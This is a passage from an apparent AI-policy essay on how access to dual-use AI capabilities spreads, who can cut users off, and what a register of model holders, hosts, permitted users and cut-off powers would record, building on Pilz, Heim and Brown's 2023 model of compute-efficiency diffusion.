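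A census would record one item in each column. The columns differ in how many parties can use the capability and how many can stop them, and these numbers can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, the number of users roughly quadrupled while the number of parties able to stop them hardly changed. More organisations could defend themselves, and more depended on the same few decisions. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the number of possible users rose far more and most of the vetoes over them disappeared.

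None of the numbers is exact. The figure of about 200 organisations does not show how many people in each had access. It also excludes those who benefited without access, such as hospitals whose software suppliers used the model to find and repair flaws. The US government is in the first column because of what it did ten days later to a successor, Mythos 5, since it never issued an order against Mythos Preview.

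The veto row also needs care where a user has alternatives. If a hospital runs GLM-5.3 through a hosting company, the company can close the account, but the hospital can move to another host, so no single host can deprive it of the model for long. Two numbers describe this position better than one: how many parties could each interrupt the service today, and how many would have to act together, at minimum, to end it for good. For a closed model, the developer can be the only party in both counts. For GLM-5.3 on rented machines, one host could interrupt the service, but ending it would take every available host, or a government with authority over all of them.

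Anthropic's rented chips resemble the hosted GLM-5.3 in this respect. If SpaceX ended the rental, Anthropic would lose capacity and might have to ration its customers, but it also rents from Amazon and Google. A Chinese developer renting a large cluster in Malaysia has fewer alternatives, because the US rule of November 2026 lets one government refuse licences for clusters worldwide.

### A model of how capability spreads

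Counts of developers imply that a capability spreads as more organisations become able to build it. The most careful version of this idea comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They start with the money i that an organisation spends on training compute and write the performance p of the resulting model as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here fₕ gives the number of calculations the money buys, and fₐ gives the performance those calculations produce. Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, so more organisations can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders stay ahead (the performance effect).

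By a rough calculation from their figures, the cost of a given performance halves about every six and a half months. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the calculations needed for one image-recognition test about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At the combined rate, a model that cost $100 million to train, the upper end of reports about GPT-4, would cost $1 million after a little more than three and a half years. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of the image test itself fell about as fast, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The cost of training language models may fall at a different rate.

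Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three kinds of actor. Large investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as big companies that build AI into their products, spend moderately. Compute-limited actors, such as academics and individuals, spend little. Large investors reach a new capability first, followed by secondary actors and then compute-limited actors, by which time the large investors have more advanced capabilities.

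For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues explicitly assume at first that everyone can use only the models they train themselves. They later discuss APIs, published weights and theft as other routes to access, but do not rework their example of the three groups to include them. Including them changes several of its conclusions.

The hospital is one of the compute-limited actors, so in the basic version it gets a flaw-finding model last, several years after the leaders. If a developer sells access, the hospital may get the model on the day of release, before rival developers with budgets thousands of times larger can match it. If the developer refuses, the hospital has to wait for another supplier. When it gets access therefore depends much more on approval than on money.

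In the basic version, the number of organisations with a capability can only grow, because efficiency never falls, but the number with access can fall. Mythos 5 had a small group of approved users on 11 June and none outside Anthropic by the end of the next day, although no developer had become less able to train a model.

Publishing a model's weights spreads its capability faster than falling training costs do. From April to August 2026, when GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on an exploit test, the trends in the calculation above would have cut training costs by only about a third, bringing few new developers into range. Once Z.ai published the weights, anyone with the hardware could run a model of that class without paying to train one.

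Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. In the basic version of their account, the length of this period depends on how fast training gets cheaper. But a single developer can end it by publishing a model's weights, and Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of such a release is immediate and irreversible. A government that planned its defences only from the trend in training costs could be years too slow.

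Selling capability as access strengthens another of Pilz and colleagues' conclusions, that overseeing the large investors can address the worst risks for a time. While the capability exists only as a hosted service, a government that can influence one developer can reach all of its users. In the basic version, the government can reach only the developer's own use, because nobody else has the capability yet. Hosted access also makes the leaders more powerful than the basic version suggests. Pilz and colleagues expect reduced competition, or even a monopoly, for the first developer to cross a threshold. If that developer sells access, it can also choose which of its customers' competitors to refuse.

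Their basic model is still useful for estimating how long a user who has lost access would have to wait for a source that does not depend on the same supplier. Training costs are a reasonable guide to that wait unless someone publishes a comparable model sooner.

### What a better count would record

A more useful register would record, for each dual-use capability, who holds it, who hosts it, whom they allow to use it, who can cut users off, and when each of these changed. Some of this is already public.

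| Field | What it would contain | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Every organisation with a working copy | The developer's name, but not how many people have copies of open weights |
| Host | Companies that run the model, and where | Cloud companies' catalogues and some regions; shadow APIs hide their sources |
| Permitted users | Number of approved organisations by country and sector | Partial totals and a few names, such as Glasswing's eleven launch partners |
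| Cut-off power | Who may refuse or end access, on what grounds and with how much notice | General terms of service; most contracts and government letters are private |
| Date | When access began, changed and ended | Release dates, and suspensions that a company or the press reports |

Epoch AI's accessibility field is a starting point. It separates open weights, API access, hosted access and unreleased models, and is filled in for 2,881 models, or 77% of the database. Replacing each model's single label with dated entries would remove much of the error about models that exist but are switched off. Mythos 5 would need at least four entries for June alone, to record its release, suspension, partial return and the end of the licence requirement.

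Permitted users would be harder to count fairly. A count of organisations treats one with a single seat the same as one with 75, and a count of seats may include people who never log in. It would help to report both organisations and active seats, with a separate total for people who can reach a model only through a product built on it, since they have less control over what it does. A developer that wants to look generous has an incentive to report the larger number, so someone else should set the definitions.

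Cut-off power, the ability to end access, is the least public field and probably the most useful one. Outsiders did not know that OpenAI could end Cursor's access after a change of owner until OpenAI announced it would. They learned the details of the US government's power over Fable 5 from a leaked letter. Terms of service give the general rules, such as Anthropic's right to withdraw approval at its sole discretion, but not any special terms a large customer may have negotiated.

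Legal reporting duties could fill some of these gaps, depending on what triggers them. Under a duty tied to training compute, like the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, regulators learn which large models exist and who developed them, but they learn nothing about users unless they ask for more. The EU's AI Office already has the power to ask, and its requests could cover hosts and conditions of access. The duty would still miss capable models trained below the threshold, such as small biological tools. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, released the same year.

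Under the November rule on rented computing power, suppliers' reports and licence applications should give US officials information about hosts and tenants, which public counts by owner leave out. The public does not get that information, and the rule covers clusters below its threshold poorly. Pilz and colleagues also suggest that large cloud companies check their customers' identities more thoroughly and watch for suspicious activity, which would produce records of users as well as machines.

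The largest gap concerns vetted access, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many applicants it rejects. Requiring companies to report total applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals by country and sector would show whether small hospitals and volunteer maintainers get access as often as banks do. This would take the companies little effort, since they must already have the numbers. Unauthorised resellers would not report, so no legal duty would remove the error that shadow APIs cause.

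### Would a register help attackers?

Publishing everything in such a register would be unwise. A list of everyone who may use the least restricted cyber models would help criminals choose whose accounts to steal, and a list of rejected hospitals would help them find targets that probably have weaker defences. Knowing where copies of closed weights are stored would help spies steal them, and Pilz and colleagues name rival companies and states among those who might try. A competitor could also use a list of customers to win them over, or to guess which industries a developer plans to enter.

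The risk differs from field to field, though. Anthropic itself named its eleven launch partners, and those companies evidently preferred publicity to secrecy. Cloud companies publish their catalogues to attract customers. An attacker gains little from the rules on who can cut off access. Learning that AWS may suspend accounts for abuse, or that the Commerce Department can demand a licence, doesn't help a criminal break in. A criminal might learn that many defenders rely on one host and attack that host, but could work this out from the catalogues and news about outages.

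Totals are also mostly safe to publish. A count of 14 European power companies with access to a model does not identify them. Small groups are the exception, because a total of one power company in a small country effectively identifies the company. Statistical offices avoid this problem in business surveys by merging small categories before they publish. A register could do the same, but it would lose some detail about the countries with the least access.

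Companies could give the names to a regulator in confidence. That moves part of the risk to the regulator, whose database would become a target. The regulator could limit the damage from a breach by collecting no passwords, network addresses or technical details of members' systems, and by deleting old entries. Companies might still hesitate to give a government a list that it could use to decide whom to cut off, particularly after the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. This worry seems more serious than the risk that the list would help criminals. It is a reason to give the names to a body that cannot order suspensions, although the US government could probably demand most of them anyway.

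Much of the benefit is possible without a central register, because the hospital needs to know only its own suppliers. A law or a standard contract could oblige each supplier to tell a customer which model it uses, who hosts it, who could end the service and how much notice the customer would get. Only that customer would receive the information, so it would help attackers and rivals very little. Under such a rule, Cursor's customers would have known about OpenAI's change-of-owner clause before SpaceX made its offer, and those who could not risk losing OpenAI's models could have arranged a second way to reach them.
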